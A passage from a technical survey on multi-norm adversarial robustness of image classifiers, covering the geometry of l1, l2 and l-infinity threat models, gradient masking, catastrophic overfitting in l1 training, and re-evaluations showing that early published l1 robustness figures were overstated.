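Suppose a model resists every change in the ℓ1 ball and every change in the ℓ∞ ball. The shortest change it might still fail on must lie outside both, so at least one value has to move by more than ε∞ and the total movement has to exceed ε1. The cheapest way to do this, measured in ℓ2, is to move one value by ε∞ and spread the rest evenly over the other d − 1 values. The length is

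$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

With the CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, the smallest change that reaches the edge of both balls moves one value by eight brightness steps and each of the others by just under one. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.218 (Croce and Hein simplify the formula slightly and get 0.2188). Robustness to the two balls alone therefore guarantees ℓ2 robustness at less than half the usual budget of 0.5.

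A linear classifier gets much more. It multiplies each input value by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. An ℓ1 attacker does best by using its whole budget on the value with the largest absolute weight, which shifts the total by ε1·max|wᵢ|. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every value and shifts the total by ε∞·Σ|wᵢ|. An ℓ2 attacker with radius r can shift it by r·√(Σwᵢ²).

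The ℓ2 attacker adds nothing as long as this last shift is no larger than the better of the other two. To find the radius for which this is true of every linear classifier, scale the weights so that neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ∞ attacker can shift the total by more than 1. Then no weight exceeds 1/ε1, and the weights sum to at most 1/ε∞ in absolute value. The ℓ2 attacker gains most when as many weights as possible sit at the limit of 1/ε1. The sum leaves room for ε1/ε∞ of them. If that number is not whole, one more weight takes up the fractional part, α. This gives

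$$\sum w_i^2 = \frac{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}{\varepsilon_1^2}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}} = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

r is the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, which is the smallest convex shape that contains both. The hull matters because a linear function reaches its maximum over the hull at a point in one of the two balls. When ε1/ε∞ is large, the terms in α are small by comparison, so r is nearly √(ε1·ε∞), the geometric mean of the two budgets.

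On CIFAR-10, ε1/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so r = 12/√382.25 = 0.614. Croce and Hein report 0.6178, which does not match their formula, but both numbers are above 0.5, so their conclusion stands. On ImageNet, √(255 × 4/255) is exactly 2, and the full formula differs from 2 only in the fifth decimal place. Croce and Hein test ImageNet models at an ℓ2 budget of 2 partly because of this match and partly to keep accuracy in a reasonable range, around 40%.

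The same formulas, applied to the other budgets in the first table, show where E-AT's reasoning holds.

| Budgets | ℓ2 budget tested | Radius guaranteed by the two balls | Radius guaranteed for a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Maini and colleagues | 2 | 0.458 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.600 |
| CIFAR-10, Madaan and colleagues | 0.502 | 0.144 | 0.496 |
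| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein | 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.614 |
| ImageNet, Croce and Hein | 2 | 0.657 | 2.000 |

Neural networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, meaning they act as a linear function within each of many small regions. Croce and Hein therefore treat the last column as a rule of thumb. To test it, they took a ResNet-18 that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it with E-AT for three epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated this with several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets, from (16/255, 6) to (4/255, 24), keeping the product of the two fixed.

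The convex-hull formula gives nearly the same ℓ2 radius for every pair, while the formula for the two balls alone gives radii from 0.13 to 0.44. Croce and Hein measured each model's accuracy over a range of ℓ2 budgets and found similar results for all pairs. The small differences corresponded to differences in clean accuracy.

This favours the hull, but some of the similarity may come from the models' shared starting point. They all started from the same ℓ∞-trained network, which already had 59.8% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

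Croce and Hein's counts of which attack MAX picked for each training image support the same conclusion. MAX picked ℓ∞ most often, ℓ1 three to four times less often, and ℓ2 almost never, so ℓ2 attacks contributed very little to the training at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets.

On MNIST, where the ℓ2 budget is larger than the formula covers, models trained from scratch with E-AT had 56.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which also trains on ℓ2 attacks. SAT had higher union accuracy too, 53.9% to 50.6%, whereas E-AT had led on CIFAR-10. The union result is uncertain because E-AT's scores varied by almost 4 points between runs, but the gap under ℓ2 attacks is much larger than that.

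Croce and Hein then raised the training budgets to 0.33 for ℓ∞ and 14 for ℓ1, which increases the formula's radius to about 2.16. Fine-tuning an ℓ2-trained model for five epochs at these budgets gave a union accuracy of 56.2% at the original test budgets, higher than SAT's. Training from scratch at the larger budgets lowered union accuracy, probably because the task was harder to learn.

### Budgets decide which norm is weakest

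At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, models trained on several norms are least robust to ℓ∞ attacks, which is a result of the budgets as much as of the models. Jiang and Singh changed one budget at a time and trained ResNet-18 models from scratch with E-AT and RAMP. The table gives union accuracy in percent. The two budgets not named in a row stay at their standard values.

| Changed budget | E-AT | RAMP | Weakest norm |
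|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 2/255 | 55.4 | 59.1 | ℓ1 |
| ℓ∞ = 4/255 | 53.7 | 57.4 | ℓ1 |
| ℓ∞ = 12/255 | 28.7 | 33.3 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ∞ = 16/255 | 18.7 | 25.0 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ1 = 6 | 42.8 | 46.0 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ1 = 9 | 41.4 | 45.9 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ1 = 15 | 39.2 | 43.3 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ1 = 18 | 38.0 | 41.9 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 = 0.25 | 40.5 | 44.5 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 = 0.75 | 40.5 | 44.5 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 = 1.0 | 40.3 | 44.1 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 = 1.5 | 25.5 | 37.1 | ℓ2 |

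The ℓ∞ budget has by far the largest effect. Raising it from 4/255 to 12/255 roughly halves E-AT's union accuracy, while tripling the ℓ1 budget from 6 to 18 lowers it by less than 5 points. E-AT's accuracy on unmodified images also falls as the ℓ∞ budget grows, from 87.2% at 2/255 to 69.4% at 16/255.

RAMP has the higher union accuracy in every row, so the order of these two methods doesn't depend on the budgets. The budgets do affect the size of RAMP's lead, which is between 3 and 7 points in eleven rows and 11.6 points in the last.

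The comparison with MAX is more revealing because MAX and E-AT are close at the standard budgets. In Croce and Hein's tests at those budgets, MAX led E-AT by 1.6 points but took about three times as much computation. In Jiang and Singh's tests, MAX led by 1.0 point with ℓ∞ at 2/255 and by 10.1 points with ℓ2 at 1.5 (35.6% to 25.5%). The first two results alone would suggest that E-AT can replace MAX and save computation, but the third suggests otherwise.

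Jiang and Singh correctly attribute the collapse to E-AT's lack of ℓ2 training. Croce and Hein recommend E-AT only where the formula's radius is larger than the ℓ2 budget. Here the radius is 0.614 and the budget is 1.5, so the collapse was predictable from the method's geometry.

Jiang and Singh train RAMP on the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, which they say are ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for the standard budgets. By the usual volume formulas, the two largest are ℓ∞ and ℓ2, because in 3,072 dimensions an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 is larger than an ℓ1 ball of radius 12 by more than 700 orders of magnitude. Yet Croce and Hein's multi-norm models are much less accurate under ℓ1 than under ℓ2 at these budgets. Volume is therefore a poor guide to which attacks reduce accuracy most, and finding the weakest norm requires running them.

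### What a single budget hides

A robustness curve plots accuracy against the budget. It starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and never rises as the budget grows. Two models with the same accuracy at one budget can have very different accuracy at another.

Croce and Hein's 2021 tests give two such points for twelve CIFAR-10 models, at ℓ1 budgets of 8 and 12. These five models show the range.

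| Model | Clean | ℓ1 = 8 | ℓ1 = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, several norms | 82.0 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| AVG, from Maini and colleagues | 84.6 | 60.3 | 46.8 |
| Augustin and colleagues, ℓ2-trained | 91.1 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| Kim and colleagues, ℓ∞-trained | 81.9 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ℓ∞ defence | 79.4 | 22.4 | 16.9 |

The first two models are level at 8 and 5.1 points apart at 12. Of the last two, the model by Kim and colleagues leads by 7.7 points at 8 but trails by 1.8 at 12. This reversal is somewhat uncertain because the model by Xiao and colleagues is known to mask its gradients, so stronger attacks might lower its figures further.

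A single union accuracy score also doesn't show how much the budgets for the norms that aren't weakest could grow before the score fell. E-AT doesn't use the ℓ2 budget in training, so the four E-AT models in the ℓ2 rows of Jiang and Singh's table had the same training recipe. Their ℓ2 accuracy is 75.6% at a budget of 0.25, 57.6% at 0.75, 47.3% at 1.0 and 25.5% at 1.5. Union accuracy barely changes over the first three budgets, although ℓ2 accuracy drops by 28 points, and it falls only once ℓ2 has become the weakest norm. A union test at ℓ2 = 0.5 would not show how close that point is.

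Curves of accuracy against budget are harder to draw for several norms because each norm has its own budget, which leaves no single axis. An evaluator can scale all the budgets together, or recompute robustness to the union from stored distances like those of Scionis and colleagues. MultiRobustBench instead tests each type of attack at 20 strengths.

### When a change alters the true class

A curve has a natural end at the budget beyond which an attacker can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, because a model that keeps its original answer is then wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of image an invariance adversarial example. It calls the ordinary kind, which changes the model's answer but not the true class, a sensitivity adversarial example.

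The researchers looked for invariance examples on MNIST. For each digit they attacked, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts that don't change what a digit is. It then altered the original towards that image within the budget. People labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The program attacked 100 random test images for each norm, and the researchers also altered some images by hand.

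| ℓ∞ budget | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People gave none of the unmodified images a new label. Union tests on MNIST use this budget of 0.3. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would change its answer on the modified images that people relabeled, and the usual test would count those changes as errors. Its robust accuracy could therefore be at most about 74% to 79%, give or take 8 points because the sample is small. Croce and Hein measured 90.0% at this budget for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Some of that score comes from ignoring changes that people notice, so the network is more robust than it should be.

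Union accuracies on MNIST are 50% to 60%, well below that ceiling, so the problem does not yet affect the union score. It does affect the ℓ∞ column, and it will matter for the union score if models improve.

A formal guarantee doesn't avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model certified to be 87% accurate under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On images they altered within that budget, the model agreed with people 60% of the time for the automated attack and 12% of the time for the images made by hand. The certificate was valid, but it measured accuracy against the original labels, which were no longer right for many of these images.

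For colour photographs, the limit seems to be much higher. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, using ℓ2 changes of 19 and 22, compared with a standard budget of 2. Both pictures were hand-picked, and smaller changes might be enough to replace the object in others, so these examples don't establish a safe maximum.

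No single budget is right for every image, because the smallest change that alters the true class differs from one image to the next. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Any fixed ℓp budget will therefore be too small for some images, leaving harmless changes untested, and too large for others, rewarding a model for keeping its prediction when the true class has changed. A union rewards this error if even one of its budgets is too large.

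## Why did early ℓ1 tests overstate robustness?

Measured robust accuracy can be far too high, even at a sensible budget, if the attacks miss adversarial examples. This happened with several ℓ1 results from 2019 and 2020, for two reasons. Some models masked their gradients, which misled even well-designed gradient-based attacks. Other models had usable gradients, but the attacks used them poorly.

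A gradient-free attack helps tell these cases apart. On a model with useful gradients, it usually does less damage than a gradient-based attack because it uses less information. If it does much more damage, the gradients are misleading. The table compares the two kinds of attack using results from Tramèr and Boneh and from Maini and colleagues. The gradient-based attacks are ℓ1 versions of PGD. The gradient-free one is the Pointwise attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and restores pixels for as long as the model stays wrong. Figures are accuracies in percent, at an ℓ1 budget of 10 on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

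| Model | Tested by | ℓ1 PGD | Pointwise attack | All ℓ1 attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no robustness training | Tramèr and Boneh | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ only | Tramèr and Boneh | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, AVG | Maini and colleagues | 66.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 only | Maini and colleagues | 69.1 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | Maini and colleagues | 54.0 | 77.0 | 54.0 |
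| CIFAR-10, MSD | Maini and colleagues | 53.4 | 69.7 | 53.0 |

The ℓ∞-only and AVG models on MNIST and the ℓ1-only model on CIFAR-10 look robust under PGD but do much worse under the Pointwise attack. The AVG and MSD models on CIFAR-10 easily pass the Pointwise check, even though their scores were about 7 points too high.

### Threshold filters on MNIST

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained on, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD also did little to reduce its accuracy. But gradient-free ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks fooled it on most images. This discrepancy was puzzling until Tramèr and Boneh traced it to the network's first layer.

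That layer consists of small filters, each of which multiplies a patch of the image by a grid of weights. Nearly all the filters had tiny weights. Three had one large weight and almost nothing else, so each responded to a single pixel at a time. The layer then applies a ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Together these steps make a threshold filter, in one of two forms:

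$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,(x-0.3)) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,(x-0.7))$$

In one of the three filters, α was about 1.34 and the threshold was 0.3. A black pixel (x = 0) gives an output of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 can brighten that pixel to at most 0.3, which still gives 0, and can't darken a white pixel below 0.7. Since most MNIST pixels are black or white, an ℓ∞ attack pushes almost none of them across a threshold, and the strongest signals in the layer don't change.

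The ℓ1 attacker faces no such limit. A budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, and each would raise this filter's output from 0 to about 0.94. An ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four pixels white. But PGD picks pixels by their gradient, and a ReLU has a slope of exactly 0 below its threshold, so the gradient of a black pixel doesn't show that the filter will respond once the pixel passes 0.3. The only slope comes from the filters with tiny weights, and PGD can't use it to find which background pixels to brighten.

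Tramèr and Boneh confirmed this by plotting the loss around individual images, with one axis along the change that PGD had found and the other along the change from a gradient-free attack. The loss was flat and then rose abruptly in the gradient-free direction, which was at a right angle to the direction PGD had taken.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but only 14.0% against the Boundary attack, a gradient-free method that starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks kept 74.7% against the same PGD attack. Threshold filters would therefore have improved the ℓ2-trained network's results in training, but it did not learn them. It scored slightly worse than the ℓ∞-trained network against both gradient-based attacks but kept 81.7% accuracy against the Boundary attack.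 Under all the ℓ2 attacks combined, it had 71.8% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

### Masking in models trained on all three norms

Including ℓ∞ attacks in the training mix brings back the threshold filters, which are an easy defence against ℓ∞ changes. The filters also stop the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks from working. The training loss is then low for all three norms, and nothing pushes the network to become robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes that PGD can't find.

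Tramèr and Boneh trained MAX and AVG models on MNIST this way. No single gradient-based attack reduced accuracy below 70.0% for MAX or 62.4% for AVG. When gradient-free attacks were added and an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack, accuracy fell to 52.4% for MAX and 49.9% for AVG. Masking explains only part of this drop, because combining eight attacks across three norms lowers any model's score. The clearest sign of masking is in the ℓ2 results for MAX, where accuracy was 71.8% under the strongest gradient-based attack and 59.7% under the Boundary attack.

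The finding contradicted a common belief that training on a strong gradient-based attack protects a model from gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several norms, but acknowledged that both would require a lot of computation.

Maini and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own MAX and AVG models and with MSD.

| MNIST accuracy (%) | MAX | AVG | MSD |
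|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 PGD | 61.2 | 66.5 | 70.4 |
| Pointwise attack, ℓ1 | 65.3 | 45.4 | 70.7 |
| All ℓ1 attacks | 52.6 | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| All ℓ2 attacks | 61.9 | 60.1 | 67.9 |
| All ℓ∞ attacks | 51.0 | 65.2 | 62.7 |
| Union | 42.1 | 34.9 | 58.4 |

The 21-point gap between PGD and the Pointwise attack shows that AVG masks its gradients in this test. MAX doesn't show this sign of masking, but only because Maini and colleagues stopped its training after the fourth epoch and gave its ℓ1 training attack more restarts. More training biased the model towards ℓ∞ robustness and made it vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. The early stop probably explains why MAX has the lowest ℓ∞ accuracy of the three. AVG needed an adjustment too, so they trained it with an ℓ1 budget of 12 although the test budget was 10.

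Maini and colleagues ran a large search over training settings, and nearly every model had more than 50% union accuracy when they tested it with PGD alone. After they added the Pointwise attack, only about 10% of the MAX runs stayed above 40%, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs stayed above 50%. A researcher who used only PGD would have seen little difference between the methods and could easily have picked a model with masked gradients.

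MSD seems to do better because its training attack compares the three norms at every step, and adjusting the ℓ∞ step size reduced the number of threshold filters it learned. The same adjustment had almost no effect on MAX and AVG. However, the filters are less closely linked to gradient masking than this suggests. Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of threshold filters in a model and its accuracy under gradient-free attacks, and models with more filters were sometimes more accurate.

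Even the 50% figures from Tramèr and Boneh may be too high. Maini and colleagues' MSD model scored 65.2% on a test that imitated Tramèr and Boneh's, but 58.4% on their own. They attribute the gap to their larger set of attacks and to restarts, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across all their models. Tramèr and Boneh list 40 restarts for their PGD attacks on MNIST, although Maini and colleagues say they mention none. They list none for the gradient-free attacks, which gain most from restarts.

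### The ℓ1-only model on CIFAR-10

Colour photographs have few pixels at exactly 0 or 1, so a threshold filter offers much less protection on them. Training on ℓ1 attacks alone can still produce a model that only appears robust. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues trained a network on ℓ1 PGD that had 73.3% clean accuracy and 69.1% accuracy against the same type of attack at test time. Its accuracy fell to 8.4% under the Pointwise attack and 7.9% under all ℓ1 attacks together. Even salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white, cut its accuracy to 35.5%.

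This pattern is called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new images than on its training images. A model with catastrophic overfitting has adapted to its particular training attack, so it resists that attack even on new images but fails against a stronger one. The usual example is training with the one-step fast gradient sign method. In one such run, accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly dropped around the thirteenth epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack suddenly rose.

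Researchers associate catastrophic overfitting, where a network learns to resist the attack used in training but not stronger ones, mainly with one-step training against ℓ∞ attacks. With ℓ1 attacks, multi-step training can cause it too, as Croce and Hein showed in 2021. They trained a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 12 on ten steps of SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 version of PGD. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only one input value, which makes progress slow, so SLIDE changes a fixed share of the values at each step, by default the 1% with the steepest slopes (about 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072). At first the network resisted both SLIDE and a much stronger attack, ℓ1-APGD with 100 steps. Around the 4,000th training iteration, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high.

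The stronger attack also uses gradients, so this network's gradients were still useful to an attack that differed enough from the one used in training. The MNIST networks, in contrast, had no useful gradients.

Croce and Hein hypothesize that SLIDE's fixed share of values produces attacked images with about the same number of changed values every time, so the network learns to resist that kind of change without being trained on the rest of the threat model. Their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, varies the number of changed values as it runs, and ten steps of it were enough to train a network without collapse. The network had 60.3% accuracy under ℓ1-AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four ℓ1 attacks, and 59.7% under five older attacks combined. The small difference may mean the network had overfitted slightly to ℓ1-APGD, which is part of ℓ1-AutoAttack.

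Croce and Hein present the hypothesis as unproved, and one of their own results complicates it. Raising SLIDE's fixed share from 1% to 5% also prevented the collapse, though the model reached only about 50% accuracy, which they attribute to the weaker attack. So a fixed share isn't enough to cause the collapse, and a small share may matter more.

Results from earlier papers are consistent with this. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh noticed that a constant share made their models overfit, so they drew the share at random for each attack, from 0.5% to 20% of the values (about 15 to 614), and doubled the number of steps to 20. Their ℓ1-only model kept 66.2% accuracy under three kinds of ℓ1 attack. Maini and colleagues also varied the number of values, but only between 5 and 20, and theirs was the model whose accuracy fell to 7.9%. This isn't a controlled comparison, since Tramèr and Boneh used a smaller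 budget (7.84) and a larger network.

### Later work on why ℓ1 training fails

SLIDE and similar training attacks use coordinate descent, which at each step moves the K values with the steepest slopes by equal amounts and leaves the others unchanged. In 2023, Jiang, Liu and colleagues found in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* that this strongly favours changes to a few values. A network can overfit to such changes and remain vulnerable to ℓ1 changes that spread the same budget over more values.

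Their replacement, Fast-EG-ℓ1, takes one step along the ordinary gradient, as an ℓ2 attack would, and then projects the result onto an ℓ1 ball:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\Delta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here Δ is the change to the image, α is the step size, and ε_train is the radius of the ball, which they set to twice the test budget. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at a test budget of 12.

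| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (several steps) | 55.77 | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 (one step) | 50.27 | 0.67 |
| FGSM-RS (one step, random start) | 36.29 | 0.76 |

The new method is about four times as fast as multi-step training but 5.5 points less accurate. The change of direction doesn't explain the whole improvement over FGSM-RS. Fast-EG-ℓ1 scored 38.15% with ε_train equal to the test budget and 48.85% with ε_train at 1.5 times that budget. This is likely because projecting onto an ℓ1 ball resets the smallest changes to zero, and a larger ball resets fewer of them, so the network trains on denser changes.

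This account fits Croce and Hein's finding that a larger share of values prevents the collapse. It fits the ℓ1-only model of Maini and colleagues less well, because that model was weak against the Pointwise attack and salt-and-pepper noise, both of which concentrate the change on a few pixels. A model that had overfitted to sparse changes in general would not have been so weak against these, so this one may have overfitted to the particular sparse changes that its training attack produced.

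A related problem affects the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels and ignores the size of each change. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, attribute catastrophic overfitting there to one-step attacks that change the wrong pixels. They also find that the loss surface is rougher in ℓ0 training than in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training, which makes a single gradient a poor guide to the best pixels to change. The location of a sparse change matters in ℓ1 training too, though nobody has shown that it causes the collapse there.

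One-step training is also still prone to catastrophic overfitting under ℓ∞. *SORA* (2026) tries to prevent this by adapting the size of the attack step during training. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD adapts both its step size and the number of input values it changes. With either method, the network doesn't train only on attacks with the same fixed settings.

### The box constraint

The early ℓ1 attacks were weak for reasons unrelated to masking. One was how they handled the box constraint, which requires every pixel of the attacked image to stay between 0 and 1. An ℓ1 attacker can only make changes that lie in both the ℓ1 ball and this box, so PGD should project onto the intersection of the two.

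The attacks by Tramèr and Boneh and by Maini and colleagues first projected onto the ℓ1 ball, ignoring the requirement that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and then clipped any value outside that range. The resulting image is always one the attacker may use, but clipping can leave much of the ℓ1 budget unused.

Suppose an image has just two values, x = (0.8, 0.5), and the ℓ1 budget is 0.5. If an attack step tries to raise the first value by 0.9 and the second by 0.3, the change has an ℓ1 norm of 1.2, so it must be shrunk to fit the budget.

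Projecting onto an ℓ1 ball and then clipping can leave part of the budget unused. Projection reduces every change by the same amount, λ, and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. With a budget of 0.5, λ is 0.4 for the changes (0.9, 0.3), which become (0.5, 0). If the first value started at 0.8, it is now 1.3, so clipping brings it back to 1. The remaining change is (0.2, 0), with a norm of 0.2.

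The first value can rise by only 0.2, so the exact projection raises it by no more than that. The change becomes (0.2, 0.3), which has a norm of exactly 0.5, and the second value's change doesn't have to shrink.

The two-stage method used most of the budget to move one value beyond the allowed range of 0 to 1, and dropped the change to the second value to stay within the budget. Clipping then wasted 60% of the budget. Both early attacks skipped a pixel if it was already at 0 or 1 and the gradient pushed it outwards, but a pixel at 0.8 passes that check and can still hit the limit.

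In general, let u be the point the attack tried to reach and γᵢ the room that value i has before it hits 0 or 1. The exact projection changes value i by

$$w_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ \gamma_i)\bigr)$$

with λ = 0 if the total is then within the budget, and otherwise with the λ that makes the total equal the budget. Sorting the values is enough to find λ, so the computation takes O(d log d) time for d values, the same as ordinary projection onto an ℓ1 ball. The shortcut therefore offered no real saving in time.

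Croce and Hein prove a lemma that compares the two methods. If P_S(u) is the exact projection and A(u) is the result of projecting and then clipping, then for every u

$$\lVert P_S(u)-x\rVert_1 \;\ge\; \lVert A(u)-x\rVert_1$$

The exact method never uses a larger λ than the two-stage method, because it doesn't count movement beyond the box toward the budget. A smaller λ leaves every value with at least as large a change, so the exact method's total change is never smaller. It is strictly larger whenever the attempted change exceeds the budget, the ordinary ℓ1 projection lands outside the box, and the exact projection uses the whole budget. All three conditions hold in the example, where the norm is 0.5 for the exact method and 0.2 for the two-stage method.

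The lemma concerns the size of the change and doesn't guarantee that the larger change does more damage. In experiments, though, switching to the exact projection raised the loss and lowered the accuracy in almost every attack. The gain was slight for the two older attacks and much larger for Croce and Hein's own attack.

They also simulated single attack steps on random images to measure how much budget the two-stage method loses. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the two-stage method usually ended deep inside the ℓ1 ball, while the exact method stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, so it loses much of its budget and can't easily reach large parts of the threat model.

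The same shortcut is harmless under ℓ∞ because the ℓ∞ ball limits each value separately, so clipping twice gives the exact projection. Under ℓ2, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is small, and few values reach 0 or 1. The ℓ1 budget of 12 lets single values move from 0 to 1, so the [0, 1] box matters most under ℓ1.

### How many values should a step change?

The box also changes the best direction for a step. Without it, an ℓ1 attacker gains most by putting the entire budget on the value with the steepest slope. With it, no value can move by more than 1, so the attacker must change at least 12 values to use a budget of 12. Croce and Hein show that the best step starts with the value that has the steepest slope and works down, moving each value as far as the box allows until the budget runs out.

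For random images with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a value can move 0.5 on average before it reaches 0 or 1, and the best step at an ℓ1 budget of 12 changes about 24.7 values on average. The best number depends on the image and the gradient, so no fixed number is best everywhere. The benefit of changing many values at once gives some theoretical support to the early attacks, which changed several at a time only because changing one was too slow.

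Default attack settings could also make a model look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on twelve CIFAR-10 models, trying five values for the share of input values it changes at each step. The default of 1% was the strongest for most models, but a share of 3% lowered the robust accuracy of the AVG model from 53.8% to 51.8% and that of MSD from 53.2% to 51.7%. A single run of ℓ1-APGD, with the same 100 steps and no tuning, lowered them to 50.4% and 49.7%.

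### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein then tested five models whose authors had published ℓ1 accuracies on CIFAR-10. The table lists each published accuracy, followed by the results of three tests on 1,000 test images at an ℓ1 budget of 12. In the column for older attacks, an image counts as correct only if the model withstood all five of EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise attack.

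| Model | Published | SLIDE, 10 restarts | Five older attacks | ℓ1-AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG, Maini and colleagues | 54.0 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 7.2 |
| MSD, Maini and colleagues | 53.0 | 51.7 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 55.1 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 3.1 |
| Xu and Yang (2020), ℓ∞ training | 59.6 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
| Kim and colleagues (2020), retrained, ℓ∞ training | 81.2 | 19.9 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 66.1 |

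The three models trained on several norms lost between 3 and 7 points, so their ℓ1 robustness was real but smaller than published. The five attacks that predate Croce and Hein's paper together found nearly all of the error. Maini and colleagues had combined ℓ1 PGD with the Pointwise attack and salt-and-pepper noise, which were useful for spotting masking but much too weak to give a more accurate estimate for these models. EAD or B&B, which use gradients to search for the smallest ℓ1 change, would have lowered the published AVG and MSD figures by 3 to 5 points.

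Sampling error could explain some of the smallest drop, which was 3.1 points for Madaan and colleagues' model. A gap of that size could arise by chance if the published and new figures came from different sets of 1,000 images. The drops for AVG and MSD are too large to be explained by sampling error.

The MSD comparison is less exact than its decimals suggest. Maini and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 81.1% for the model and Croce and Hein list 82.1%, so the two tests differed in something besides the attacks. The new ℓ1 accuracy of 46.5% is also lower than the published union accuracy of 47.0%. Union accuracy can't exceed ℓ1 accuracy, so the published figure must have been too high even without stronger ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. The half-point gap is small given the difference in clean accuracy, but Croce and Hein's later union figure of 41.4% is well below both.

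Overstating ℓ1 accuracy overstates union accuracy by a smaller amount. AVG's lowest accuracy in the original test was 42.5%, under ℓ∞, and its union accuracy was 40.6%, so many of the images that the stronger ℓ1 attacks broke had probably already failed under ℓ∞. MSD's published ℓ∞ accuracy was 48.0%, so the new ℓ1 figure would make ℓ1 its weakest norm, unless stronger ℓ∞ attacks also lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy.

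The other two published figures fell sharply, and the box constraint can't be the main reason, because SLIDE uses the two-stage projection and still cut the robust accuracy of Xu and Yang's model from 59.6% to 13.9%. The original tests must have used much weaker attacks than SLIDE, which had been available since 2019.

The figure for Kim and colleagues comes from a retrained model. They couldn't share their models for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained new ones with the official code and tested the one that was most robust under ℓ1. It matched the published ℓ∞ accuracy but not the published clean accuracy. An imperfect copy could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly one of 66.

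Both claims also looked implausible compared with the results for similar models. Neither network had trained on ℓ1 attacks, yet their published ℓ1 accuracies were higher than those of all three models that had. Two other ℓ∞-trained networks in Croce and Hein's test, from Carmon and colleagues and from Engstrom and colleagues, had ℓ1 accuracies of 8.3% and 4.9%.

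## How does AutoAttack test a model under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞?

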